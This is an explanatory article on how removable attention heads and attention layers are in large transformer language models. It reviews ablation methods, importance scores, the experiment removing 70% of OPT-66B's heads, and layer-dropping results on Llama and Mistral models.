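# How attention head redundancy changes with language model scale

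## What it means for an attention head to be redundant

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Almost all such models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that share a design but have their own attention heads. An attention head is a small unit that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the heads in a block work in parallel. A head is redundant if the trained model performs about as well without it. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, call such a head "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification matters because the same head may become indispensable once other heads are removed.

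Researchers first found in 2019 that many heads are redundant in this sense. Michel and colleagues switched off 20% of the heads of an English-to-French translation model, and 40% of the heads of BERT, an early Google model for tasks such as classifying sentences, without a noticeable loss in performance. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 heads that process the source sentence in an English-to-Russian translation model, which lowered its score on BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality, by 0.15 points. These models had between 144 and 288 heads each, while large language models have thousands. In 2022, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, reported that OPT-66B, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters, keeps most of its accuracy without 70% of its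 heads. This made it pressing to know whether the removable share grows with the size of the model.

### The block, the residual stream and the head

For each token of the input a transformer carries a running vector, the residual stream. A block changes this vector in two steps. Its attention layer combines information from all tokens up to the current one and adds the result to the current vector. Its feed-forward layer, which treats every token separately, then adds a second result. If $z^{\ell}$ stands for the residual stream on entry to block $\ell$, then

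$$t^{\ell} = z^{\ell} + \mathrm{MHA}^{\ell}(\mathrm{LN}(z^{\ell})), \qquad z^{\ell+1} = t^{\ell} + \mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}(t^{\ell})$$

where MHA ("multi-headed attention") is the attention layer, FFN the feed-forward layer, and LN a normalisation that rescales each vector. Both layers only ever add to the stream. Deleting one contribution therefore leaves all the earlier ones in place, and the later blocks still receive a usable input. Without this property, cutting a component out of a finished model would usually wreck it.

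Now let $M$ be the input to the attention layer, with one row per token. Head $h$ has three weight matrices, $W_q^h$, $W_k^h$ and $W_v^h$, which turn each row into a query, a key and a value, each a vector of length $d_h$. The head computes

$$s^h(M) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{M W_q^h (W_k^h)^{\top} M^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad A^h(M) = s^h(M)\, M W_v^h$$

The product inside the softmax compares every token's query with every token's key. The softmax turns each row of comparisons into nonnegative weights that sum to one, and a mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero. So the head's output for a token, a row of $A^h(M)$, is a weighted average of the values of that token and the tokens before it.

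The layer places the outputs of its $H$ heads side by side and multiplies them by an output matrix $W_o$:

$$\mathrm{MHA}(M) = [A^1(M);\dots;A^H(M)]\,W_o = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^h(M)\,W_o^h$$

Here $W_o^h$ is the $d_h$ rows of $W_o$ that multiply the output of head $h$. The version on the right is the useful one for pruning, since it gives each head a separate term in the residual stream. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this version. OPT-66B has 64 attention layers with 72 heads each, or 4,608 heads in total, and they hold 21.7 billion of its 66 billion parameters.

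Grouped-query attention, which now predominates in large models according to *HydraHead* (2026), departs from these formulas by dividing the query heads into groups that each share one set of keys and values. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues proposed it in *GQA* (2023) to speed up text generation, which is slow because the model must load the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, the KV cache, at every step. A version of Google's T5-XXL model with eight groups scored 47.1 on average over their tasks, against 47.2 for ordinary attention, and took 0.28 seconds per sample instead of 1.51. Sharing also complicates the counting of heads, because a "head" in such a model normally means a query head. Removing one saves its query weights and its strip of $W_o$, but the shared keys and values have to stay as long as any other head in the group uses them.

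### Removing a head

Experimenters remove head $h$ by setting $A^h(M)$ to zero, which removes its term from the sum. This is called zero-ablation. The other heads in the same layer are unaffected, but every later layer receives a changed input. To remove the head permanently, experimenters can then delete its query, key and value matrices and its part of $W_o$.

A head's output has to be zeroed before the multiplication by $W_o$, which mixes the heads together. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the mixing. The paper compared this code with the correct procedure on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. The effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

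Mean-ablation is a gentler alternative that replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing removes both the constant part of a head's output and the part that varies with the input, while averaging removes only the varying part. Later layers were trained with the constant part present, so some of the damage from zeroing may come from unfamiliar input rather than lost information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well under zero-ablation than under mean-ablation.

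### The prunable fraction

The prunable fraction of a model is the largest share of its heads that one can remove while a stated score falls by no more than a stated tolerance. Suppose a model has $N$ heads, and let $S_k$ be its score after the removal of the first $k$ heads in some fixed order. For a tolerance $\tau$,

$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\,\max\{\,k : S_0 - S_k \le \tau\,\}$$

The number of redundant heads depends on the score, the tolerance, the order of removal, and whether the model is trained further during or after removal. A claim that "half the heads are redundant" has no definite meaning unless all four are known.

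Take an invented model with an accuracy of 70% on some test, from which an experimenter removes heads a tenth at a time:

| Heads removed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.0 | 69.8 | 69.4 | 68.6 | 67.3 | 65.2 | 58.0 |
| Drop in points | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 12.0 |

For the same model in the same experiment, the prunable fraction is 20% with a tolerance of 1 point and 50% with a tolerance of 5 points. A very small tolerance can also be smaller than the sampling error. On a test of 500 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a drop of 1 point may well be chance.

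Accuracy can also hide the damage from removing a head. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, and every head is redundant by that measure. It got 99.5% of a simple copying task right, but removing a head could make it much less confident without changing its answers. The log-probability of the correct answer changes in both cases, so it is the more sensitive score, although most pruning work on large models reports accuracy.

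Researchers usually measure a large model's accuracy by prompting it. The model performs the task from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights. BERT belongs to an older practice, in which developers train the model further on labelled examples of each task. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this the fine-tuning paradigm in *Explainability for Large Language Models*. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, just the task itself, such as an English sentence and a request for the German. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved translations before the new sentence. The choice of prompt can affect which heads seem redundant, since a head that looks up words in the solved examples has nothing to look up in a zero-shot prompt.

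Further training greatly affects how many heads can be removed. Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate and added a penalty on the expected number of open gates. They then continued training the part of the model that processes the source sentence while the penalty gradually closed gates. The surviving heads had time to adapt, and some took over functions of the lost ones. Michel and colleagues removed heads without retraining, so their 20% and Voita and colleagues' 79% measure different quantities. The models also differed.

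Voita and colleagues also trained models from scratch with only the heads that survived pruning, and these models did worse than the pruned ones. In the smallest configuration, the model trained from scratch scored 28.41 BLEU, compared with 28.90 for the pruned model and 29.6 for the full model. So heads that can be removed from a trained model may still have helped during its training.

### The order of removal

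The obvious way to rank heads is to remove each one alone, run the test, and record the drop in the score. This takes one run of the test per head. For OPT-66B, which Bansal and colleagues tested on 14 tasks with zero, one and five solved examples in the prompt, it would have meant 4,608 × 14 × 3 runs, or nearly 200,000, on a model of 66 billion parameters. They judged this infeasible and used a score that Michel and colleagues had applied to heads in 2019:

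$$IS_h = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left| A^h([x;y])^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(y \mid x)}{\partial A^h([x;y])} \right|$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the correct answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. The score is the expected absolute value of the product of the head's output and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output.

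The formula comes from multiplying each head's output by a switch $\xi_h$, which is 1 when the head is present and 0 when it is absent. The derivative of the loss with respect to the switch, taken at 1, measures how steeply the loss changes as the head is turned down, and by the chain rule it equals the product in the formula. Following that slope in a straight line from 1 to 0 estimates the effect of removing the head entirely. The absolute value prevents examples on which the head helps from cancelling those on which it does harm. One forward and one backward pass over the data give the scores of all heads, however many there are. For the models of 2019, Michel and colleagues found that removing heads in the order of these scores worked better than ordering them by the measured effect of removing each head alone.

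The gradient-based importance score estimates the effect of removing one head while all the others are present, so it gives little information about which heads can be removed together. Chen and colleagues tried every way of keeping 3, 6 or 9 of the 12 heads in the last attention layer of an image-recognition transformer. The output of the best subset diverged from that of the intact model by 62% to 81% less than the output of the subset selected by the gradient-based score, though the differences in accuracy were small (81.5% against 80.6% with three heads left). Such an exhaustive check is infeasible for thousands of heads. By definition, though, the fraction of heads that can be pruned using importance scores is a lower bound on the fraction that could be pruned in the best possible order.

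### Why removing a head may do no harm

A small drop in the score does not reveal its cause. At least four different situations produce one, and they call for different checks.

A head may be redundant because it outputs almost nothing. Its output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it is close to zero when the vectors that receive most of the weight are close to zero. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, mostly by comparing the size of a head's output with that of the other heads in its layer. Using the best measure for each model, they could zero 12% of the heads on average and keep accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. They chose the heads separately for each input, so the 12% is not a fixed set of heads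 that could be deleted permanently. Many of these heads are inactive only on some inputs, often because they attend to a token that carries little information.

Another head may do the same work. Voita and colleagues found several heads that tracked the same grammatical relation. If two heads really are duplicates, removing either one is harmless and removing both is not, which is something that tests of single heads cannot detect. In the simplified mathematical model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a layer needs roughly one head for each hidden feature of the data, and the surplus can go. Chen and colleagues test for duplication directly. They remove head $i$, rescale the output of head $j$ by whatever factor $\alpha$ best restores the model's output, and compute

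$$S_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{\min_{\alpha} D_{i \to j}(\alpha)}{D_i}$$

where $D_i$ is the change in the output when head $i$ is simply missing, and $D_{i \to j}(\alpha)$ the change that remains after the rescaling. A value near 1 means that head $j$ can make good nearly all of the loss. In their image model the gradient-based importance score was only weakly related to this quantity (a rank correlation of 0.24), and the best substitute for a given head often changed from one image to the next.

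Other components may also respond to the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In this case, the substitute does little until the original head is removed. GPT-2 small has three heads that copy the right name to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", and eight documented backups for them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing heads one at a time from the intact model identifies these backups hardly better than chance (0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Comparing the heads before and after removing the original three scored 0.94. Components other than heads can also compensate. In Llama 3.1 8B, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) traces part of the repair to the final normalisation of the residual stream. A head with effective backups can therefore look redundant even when the intact model uses it.

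Finally, a head may seem redundant because the test doesn't involve what the head does. Michel and colleagues could prune about 40% of BERT's heads when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and up to 60% when it was to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They fine-tuned BERT separately for each task, so the weights also differed somewhat. They cautioned that their results held for specific and rather small test sets, and repeated the removal of single heads on a second set of texts from other domains. The effects on the two sets correlated at above 0.5. This is good evidence that some heads matter generally, but others could still matter only on certain kinds of text. For example, a head that the model uses only to find a fact many pages back will seem redundant on any test made up of short questions.

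## Removing 70% of the attention heads of OPT-66B

OPT-66B is one of the models Meta released in 2022 as open counterparts to OpenAI's GPT-3. Bansal and colleagues chose it because it was the largest publicly downloadable model of its type at the time. They zero-ablated its heads a tenth at a time, without further training, and measured the remaining model's accuracy on 14 tasks. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were removed.

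### How the experiment worked

The tasks were existing tests of reading, common sense and basic science. ARC has an easy and a hard set of science exam questions, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. The task in CB and RTE is to decide whether one text supports another, and in WSC it is to identify what a pronoun refers to. The test software adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to each option's tokens and takes the option with the highest total as the model's choice.

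For each task and each kind of prompt (with zero, one or five solved examples, picked at random), Bansal and colleagues computed the gradient-based importance score of every head and sorted the heads from least to most important. The accompanying code, Amazon's *llm interpret*, computes the scores once, on the intact model, using up to 2,500 of the task's training examples. It measures accuracy on separate test or validation questions. It sorts the heads of all 64 layers in a single list, so a layer could in principle lose all 72 of its heads.

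Bansal and colleagues then zeroed the heads in list order, 10% at a time up to 90%, and measured the accuracy after each step. At the 70% step, the code switches off 3,225 heads and leaves 1,383, an average of about 22 per layer. The remaining heads are spread unevenly because the most important heads cluster in the middle layers. This clustering appears for the individual tasks as well as for their average.

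There are 42 lists of heads, one for each combination of the 14 tasks and three kinds of prompt. A flat curve therefore means that for each combination, the model can largely do without some set of 3,225 heads, though not necessarily the same set each time.

### How much accuracy the model lost

Bansal and colleagues show the results for single tasks only as curves. But they also tested the removal of heads and feed-forward layers together, and for this they print the average accuracy over all tasks, rounded to whole percentages. The averages for removing only heads or only feed-forward layers are as follows:

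| Share removed | Heads, zero-shot | Heads, one-shot | Heads, five-shot | Feed-forward, zero-shot | Feed-forward, one-shot | Feed-forward, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57 | 57 | 59 | 57 | 57 | 59 |
| 10% | 57 | 57 | 59 | 57 | 58 | 60 |
| 20% | 57 | 57 | 58 | 56 | 48 | 56 |
| 30% | 57 | 57 | 59 | 46 | 41 | 48 |
| 40% | 57 | 57 | 58 | 40 | 35 | 42 |
| 50% | 57 | 57 | 58 | 36 | 35 | 38 |
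| 60% | 56 | 56 | 57 | – | – | – |
| 70% | 53 | 50 | 53 | – | – | – |

Removing 60% of the heads lowers accuracy by 1 or 2 points. Removing 70% lowers it by 4 points zero-shot, 7 points one-shot and 6 points five-shot. With a tolerance of 2 points, 60% of the heads can therefore be removed in all three settings. The better-known figure of 70% is roughly where the curve bends, and by then the model has already lost some accuracy.

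These averages may be slightly worse than those from the single-task curves. According to the captions, Bansal and colleagues used one list of heads for all tasks here, sorted by average importance score, but a separate list for each task in the curves. The sample command in Amazon's code uses a task-specific list for this experiment too, so it is not certain which kind they used. If the captions are right, the table is the better guide to what one could permanently delete, since a general-purpose model needs a single set of heads for all its tasks.

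Bansal and colleagues present the result as a finding about in-context learning, by which they mean performing a task from a prompt, with or without solved examples. The averages give little information about learning from examples in particular. Five examples raise the intact model's accuracy only from 57% to 59%. With 70% of the heads removed, the model scores 53% with either five examples or none, so this small benefit disappears. With one example it scores 50%, lower than with none. The differences are small and the figures are rounded, but the flat part of the curve seems to reflect mainly what the model can do without examples.

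### Heads and feed-forward layers

Feed-forward layers were much harder to remove than attention heads. OPT-66B has only 64 feed-forward layers, so Bansal and colleagues could remove each one alone and record the change in accuracy. With zero or one example in the prompt, removing any single one of the first 30 left accuracy about the same or better on the vast majority of tasks. Removing several together soon lowered accuracy. Average zero-shot accuracy held up with as many as 20% of the layers (12) removed, then fell by 10 points at the next step. Average one-shot accuracy held up only to 10% (six layers). So about 30 layers look redundant one at a time, but only six to 12 can be removed together, at least in the order that Bansal and colleagues used. A few tasks were less affected. For example, zero-shot accuracy on RTE did not change with 30% of the feed-forward layers removed.

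The comparison with heads is not quite even, because Amazon's code ranks the feed-forward layers by their effect on accuracy in the evaluation itself but ranks the heads on training examples. This difference should have made the feed-forward layers look easier to remove, so it cannot explain why they were harder.

The difference in size, however, makes heads look easier to remove than feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer of OPT-66B consists mainly of two matrices of 9,216 × 36,864 numbers, or about 679 million parameters, the same number as in 144 heads. An experimenter can remove individual heads throughout the model and keep the useful ones beside them, but has to remove each feed-forward layer whole, including any useful parts. It would be fairer to compare whole feed-forward layers with whole attention layers, or single heads with small groups of neurons within a feed-forward layer.

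Pruning feed-forward neurons can also cause damage in more than one way. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares two tasks. When the model has to complete a sentence with the right name, attention heads perform the main computation, and pruning neurons corrupts the context those heads use. When it has to compare years, the feed-forward layers perform the main computation, so pruning their neurons removes it. A task can therefore depend on the feed-forward layers even when attention heads seem to carry it out.

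Bansal and colleagues also removed attention heads and feed-forward layers together. The model lost 5 points in the zero-shot setting without 70% of the heads and 20% of the feed-forward layers, 6 points in the one-shot setting without 70% and 10%, and 4 points in the five-shot setting without 60% and 20%. These losses are close to the sums of the separate losses in the table. But in the five-shot setting, removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the feed-forward layers together lost 13 points, while removing them separately lost only 6 and 3. In that case, removing one kind of component does more damage when much of the other is also missing.

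### How many parameters the heads contain

Each head of OPT-66B has a query, a key and a value matrix of 9,216 × 128 numbers, and a strip of the output matrix of the same size. Leaving out small bias terms, this makes

$$4 \times 9{,}216 \times 128 = 4{,}718{,}592$$

parameters per head, and 21.7 billion for all 4,608 heads. Seventy per cent of that is 15.2 billion. The paper gives about 15.7 billion, and so does Amazon Science's *Do large language models really need all those layers*, an article in which the researchers summarise their work. That would be 72% of the heads, so it is probably a slip. It has no bearing on the measured accuracies.

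Removing 70% of the heads takes out 15.2 billion parameters, which is 23% of the model. Most of the remaining parameters, about 43.5 billion, are in the feed-forward layers. Removing 12 of these layers takes out 8.2 billion parameters by the same arithmetic (the paper gives about 8.5 billion), more than half as many as removing 3,225 heads. Removing both the heads and the 12 layers takes out 23.4 billion parameters, or 35% of the model, and lowers the zero-shot result by 5 points.

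In newer models with grouped-query attention, where heads share keys and values, removing one query head saves only half as many parameters as removing a head of the same dimensions from OPT-66B.

### What average accuracy can hide

Even a model that has lost its abilities gets some answers right on multiple-choice tests. Seven of the 14 tasks have two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50%, and ARC questions typically have four. The lowest averages that Bansal and colleagues report are about 35%, for models without half of their feed-forward layers. If that is roughly the lowest score a model can get, the intact model is only 22 points above it in the zero-shot setting. A drop of 4 points is then almost a fifth of what the model could lose, and the 7-point drop in the one-shot setting is almost a third.

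Another problem is MultiRC, a reading comprehension test on which the unpruned model already has low accuracy, as Meta's researchers had also found. Pruning could hardly lower its accuracy much further, so MultiRC, which makes up a fourteenth of the average, helps keep the average flat.

Zero-shot accuracy on WSC and CB rose when 70% of the heads were removed. Bansal and colleagues report this as an oddity but do not explain it. Chance may explain it, because the tests have only about 100 questions for WSC and 60 for CB, which gives standard errors of about 5 and 7 points at 50% accuracy. Another possibility is that the model cannot really do the task and favors one answer. Its accuracy would then depend on how often that answer is correct, and any change that makes it favor a different answer could raise the score. Removing a single feed-forward layer could change accuracy on WSC by up to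 20 points in either direction, which fits this explanation.

Some heads may also harm performance. *SEAL* (2025) reports the effect of removing one head at a time from LongChat-7B, a model for long texts, and asking it to find a number of up to five digits in the text. Removing certain heads lowered accuracy by about 20% or more, and removing others raised it by as much. The same heads had similar effects in medium and long texts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. No such check exists for WSC and CB. Whatever caused the gains on these two tasks, they can offset losses on others in the 14-task average, where a loss of 14 points on one task counts for only 1 point.

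Accuracy may also not reveal a loss of confidence, as with GPT-2 small on the copying task. Confidence is often measured by perplexity, which rises as a model gives lower probabilities to the actual next tokens of a text. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), pruning parts of layers in newer models with 4 to 8 billion parameters harmed perplexity more than accuracy. At 12.5% pruning, Gemma-3-4B's average multiple-choice accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.8% for the intact model. Perplexity is also an unreliable substitute for accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rival pruning method gave lower perplexity but also lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and programming. Bansal and colleagues report only accuracy for OPT-66B, so it is unclear how much its predictions of ordinary text suffered.

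A pruned model can also lose something that the test does not measure. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), three pruned models kept their language-modelling performance on the benchmark used to select the heads, and in several cases improved it, but they reproduced 44% to 94% fewer of the passages that the intact models had memorised from their training data. Some people would welcome that loss, but the benchmark did not detect it. The 14 tasks used by Bansal and colleagues also leave out most of what people use a language model for, such as writing long answers or programs. Their prompts contained at most five examples, and every task was in a single language.

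### Whether a better order would allow more pruning

The problems with accuracy suggest that the damage may be greater than it looks. But a better order of removal might do less damage, because Bansal and colleagues never revised their ranking of the heads, although a head's importance can change as others are removed. They acknowledge that such a greedy order is not the best one and cite earlier work in which it underestimated how many heads could be removed. Their own results also show that the order could be better, since with 70% of the heads removed, the model did better on ReCoRD, a reading test, with the order averaged over all tasks than with the order computed for ReCoRD itself.

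The obvious remedy is to recompute the scores as heads are removed. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) did this with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2 2B. It removed the lowest-scoring 20% of the heads, rescored the rest, removed the lowest 20% of those, and so on, then kept the last version whose loss and accuracy were both within a set limit. It treated a head at each position in the prompt as a separate unit, so a head could be removed at one position and kept at another. Five such rounds leave 33% of the units, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. Removing 70% of OPT-66B's heads this way would take five or six rounds of scoring instead of one, and it might well preserve more accuracy.

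Even an imperfect ranking can be much better than none. Bansal and colleagues do not report results for removing heads at random, so their curves do not show how much the ranking contributed. *Mechanistic Failure Modes* makes this comparison on the task with years. Removing a random half of the heads reduced the model's accuracy to 1.0% and weakened its preference for correct over incorrect years by 92.5%. Removing the half with the smallest weights weakened that preference by 67.7%. The OPT-66B result likewise applies only to the 70% of heads with the lowest scores, and it gives no reason to think that most heads are interchangeable.

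### One model of one size

Bansal and colleagues report pruning results only for OPT-66B. Amazon's code contains a comment about removing single heads from OPT-125M, the smallest model in the family, but the paper gives no results for it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether larger models have a larger share of redundant heads. Michel and colleagues' older results on much smaller models cannot replace results from a small OPT model, because those models had a different architecture and training. Showing a trend with size would require running the same tests on several models that differ in little besides size.

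It is also unclear whether the result is typical of large models. Bansal and colleagues suggested that OPT-66B may have had too little training, in which case a better-trained model of the same size might need more of its heads. They proposed repeating the study on models further trained to follow instructions, and Amazon Science called for tests of newer models.

A published replication on a newer model with 30 billion parameters or more is hard to find. Several later experiments removed heads from newer but much smaller models, using different methods. *SEAL* removed heads one at a time from a model with 7 billion parameters. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, but they chose which heads to remove separately for each input. Neither experiment measured how many heads one could permanently remove from a model the size of OPT-66B.

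## Removing whole attention layers

The nearest equivalent of the OPT-66B experiment on a newer large model removed whole attention layers instead of single heads. In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed attention layers from models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, without further training. When they removed half of the 80 attention layers of Llama-2-70B, a Meta model from 2023, its average accuracy fell from 73.9% to 71.5%, and it generated text 48% faster. Removing an attention layer removes all its heads, so at least 50% of this model's heads can be pruned if a 2.4-point drop in average accuracy is acceptable.

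### What remains of the block

Removing the attention layer of block $\ell$ deletes the first of the block's two additions to the residual stream. The stream then goes straight to the feed-forward layer:

$$z^{\ell+1} = z^{\ell} + \mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}(z^{\ell})$$

He et al. also delete the normalisation in front of the attention layer, since nothing else uses it. The block can still process each token, but only the remaining attention layers can move information between tokens. A model with no attention layers would have to predict the next token from the current one alone.

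Removing a whole attention layer also removes its keys and values, including any that its heads share. Removing half of the attention layers shrinks the KV cache of Llama-2-70B from 20 to 10 gigabytes for 32 texts of 2,048 tokens. For Llama-2-13B, which does not use grouped-query attention, the cache shrinks from 52 to 26 gigabytes.

### Choosing the layers

He and colleagues rank the layers by how much each one changes the direction of the residual stream. Let $z_i^{\ell}$ be the stream for token $i$ before the attention layer, and $t_i^{\ell}$ the stream after the layer has added its output. Over $n$ tokens of sample text, the layer's importance score is

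$$S^{\ell} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{z_i^{\ell} \cdot t_i^{\ell}}{\lVert z_i^{\ell}\rVert\,\lVert t_i^{\ell}\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same score for whole blocks and calls it Block Influence.

Suppose that a layer's output is at right angles to the stream. If the output is as long as the stream, the similarity is 0.71 and the score is 0.29. If it is a tenth as long, the similarity is 0.995 and the score is 0.005. Later layers normalise the stream first, so their input depends mostly on its direction and is nearly the same with or without the small output. A high similarity therefore suggests a small contribution, but doesn't prove it, since a later layer could still be very sensitive to a small change in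 a particular direction.

When attention layers are ranked by the cosine similarity between their input and output, the output has to include the residual stream. He and colleagues removed the eight attention layers ranked least important from Mistral-7B. Average accuracy on four tests was 65.3% when the ranking included the stream and 37.7% when it used the layer's output alone. Cosine similarity ignores length, so without the stream, a layer looks important even if its output is tiny, as long as that output points in a new direction.

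They also compared the score with simpler ways of choosing layers. The intact Mistral-7B averages 67.0% on these four tests.

| Order of removal | 4 of 32 layers | 8 of 32 layers | 12 of 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.5 | 49.6 | 39.4 |
| Last layers first | 66.9 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| Lowest score first | 67.0 | 66.9 | 64.8 |

Attention layers are not generally dispensable, since removing eight at random lowers performance by 17 points. But removing the last eight works as well as choosing eight by score, so the score matters only when more layers are removed. A better score may allow slightly more pruning. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results than cosine similarity with a score based on entropy, a measure of how much information the vectors carry. With this score, accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B also began to fall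 after about 12 layers were removed.

Recomputing the scores after each removal did not help. When He and colleagues removed eight layers from Mistral-7B, rescoring gave 62.1%, compared with 66.9% when they scored all the layers once. Rescoring may still help with single heads, where the scores come from gradients, but this result is a reason not to assume it will.

### Accuracy and speed

For most models, He and colleagues averaged accuracy over eight multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. They measured speed on a single graphics card, with prompts and answers of 2,048 tokens each. These are their results for Llama-2-70B:

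| Layers removed (of 80) | Accuracy without attention layers | Speed | Accuracy without feed-forward layers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.9 | 1.00× | 73.9 | 1.00× |
| 4 | 73.8 | 1.06× | 73.2 | 1.04× |
| 8 | 73.7 | 1.12× | 72.5 | 1.05× |
| 16 | 73.8 | 1.21× | 65.9 | 1.08× |
| 32 | 73.8 | 1.35× | 55.7 | 1.17× |
| 40 | 71.5 | 1.48× | – | – |
| 48 | 66.9 | 1.62× | – | – |

Accuracy stays flat until 40% of the attention layers are gone, and at 50% it has fallen by 2.4 points. This loss is small compared with the model's margin over guessing. Half of the eight tests offer two options and half offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. The intact model scores 36 points above that, and the loss is about 7% of this margin. In the zero-shot setting, OPT-66B lost almost a fifth of a much smaller margin when 70% of its heads were removed. Llama-2-70B loses about as large a share when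 60% of its attention layers are removed.

The table also compares removing whole attention layers with removing whole feed-forward layers, which Bansal and colleagues' experiment did not do. Removing 16 attention layers lowers Llama-2-70B's score by 0.1 points, while removing 16 feed-forward layers lowers it by 8 points. Each feed-forward layer contains more parameters than an attention layer, but removing attention layers still speeds up the model more, because removing feed-forward layers does not shrink the KV cache. He and colleagues also ranked both kinds of layer in a single list, where the first feed-forward layer came after 14 attention layers in Mistral-7B and after 18 in Llama-2-13B.

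The smaller models lost little accuracy without a fifth or a quarter of their attention layers:

| Model | Layers removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8 of 32 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 1.23× |
| Mistral-7B | 12 of 32 | 70.3 | 67.3 | 1.40× |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 of 32 | 67.6 | 67.4 | 1.16× |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 of 32 | 67.6 | 65.8 | 1.26× |
| Llama-2-13B | 8 of 40 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 1.13× |
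| Llama-2-13B | 16 of 40 | 68.2 | 66.1 | 1.29× |
| Llama-2-13B | 20 of 40 | 68.2 | 64.9 | 1.40× |

The averages for Llama-3-8B cover only four of the tests, so they are not comparable with the others. In the journal version of the paper, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that removing half of Llama-3-70B's attention layers reduced performance by 1.8% and increased speed by 43.4%.

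With half their attention layers removed, Llama-2-13B loses 3.3 points and Llama-2-70B loses 2.4. *DeltaLLM* (2025) also found larger losses in the small model Phi 3.5 than He and colleagues had found at 70 billion parameters, after removing both kinds of layer. Two or three models from different families cannot establish a trend with size.

In an independent experiment, *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) removed the last attention layers from Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, without scoring any of the layers. The 13-billion-parameter model averaged 56.8 without a third of its attention layers, compared with 58.5 intact. The paper reports this as a 1.8% drop, although the abstract of a workshop version gives 0.9%. The paper also reports an 18% speedup for this model, but its timing tables are for the 7-billion-parameter model.

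### Why later layers go first

In every model for which He and colleagues plotted the order of removal, the score mostly selects later attention layers first. Men and colleagues attribute the high similarity of later layers to the growth of the residual stream. In an untrained transformer of the usual design, the expected squared length of the stream increases in proportion to depth, while the size of each layer's output stays within a fixed limit. The outputs therefore become smaller relative to the stream.

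To see the size of this effect, suppose that every addition has the same length and is at right angles to the stream. After $L$ additions the stream is $\sqrt{L}$ times as long as one addition, and the cosine similarity before and after the next one is

$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{L+1}}$$

The score is 0.106 after four additions and 0.008 after 64, so a later layer gets a much lower score than an early one even though both add vectors of the same length.

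Attention layers are easier to remove than feed-forward layers, and the growth of the residual stream cannot explain this difference, because both kinds of layer add to the same stream. *GatePrune* (2025) notes that attention layers in the middle and later parts of a model often have far lower scores than the feed-forward layers beside them. Men and colleagues removed parts of the last block of Llama-2-7B and tested the model on 100 extracts from books. Perplexity was 7.60 for the intact model, 7.65 without the last attention layer, 12.35 without the last feed-forward layer, and 13.37 without the whole block. They suggest that the last feed-forward layer is part of the final step that turns the residual stream into a prediction. An attention layer at the same depth has less opportunity to be useful, since only one feed-forward layer remains to process the information it brings in.

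In the 2026 version, He and colleagues give three reasons why attention layers make only small changes: each token attends to few others, the vectors of different tokens have become similar, and the layer's outputs are small. The similarity matters because when all the values are nearly the same, their weighted average barely depends on which tokens the head attends to.

They also found this redundancy, as measured by the scores, in randomly initialised models. In the 2024 version, they had traced the scores through the training of MAP-Neo-7B, using checkpoints its developers had published, and attention layers scored lower than feed-forward layers at every stage. So a low score is partly a product of the architecture. An untrained model has no useful layers, so its low scores cannot mean that training made some layers superfluous. Evidence of redundancy has to come from the accuracy a model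 keeps after layers are removed, which the cosine score can only help predict.

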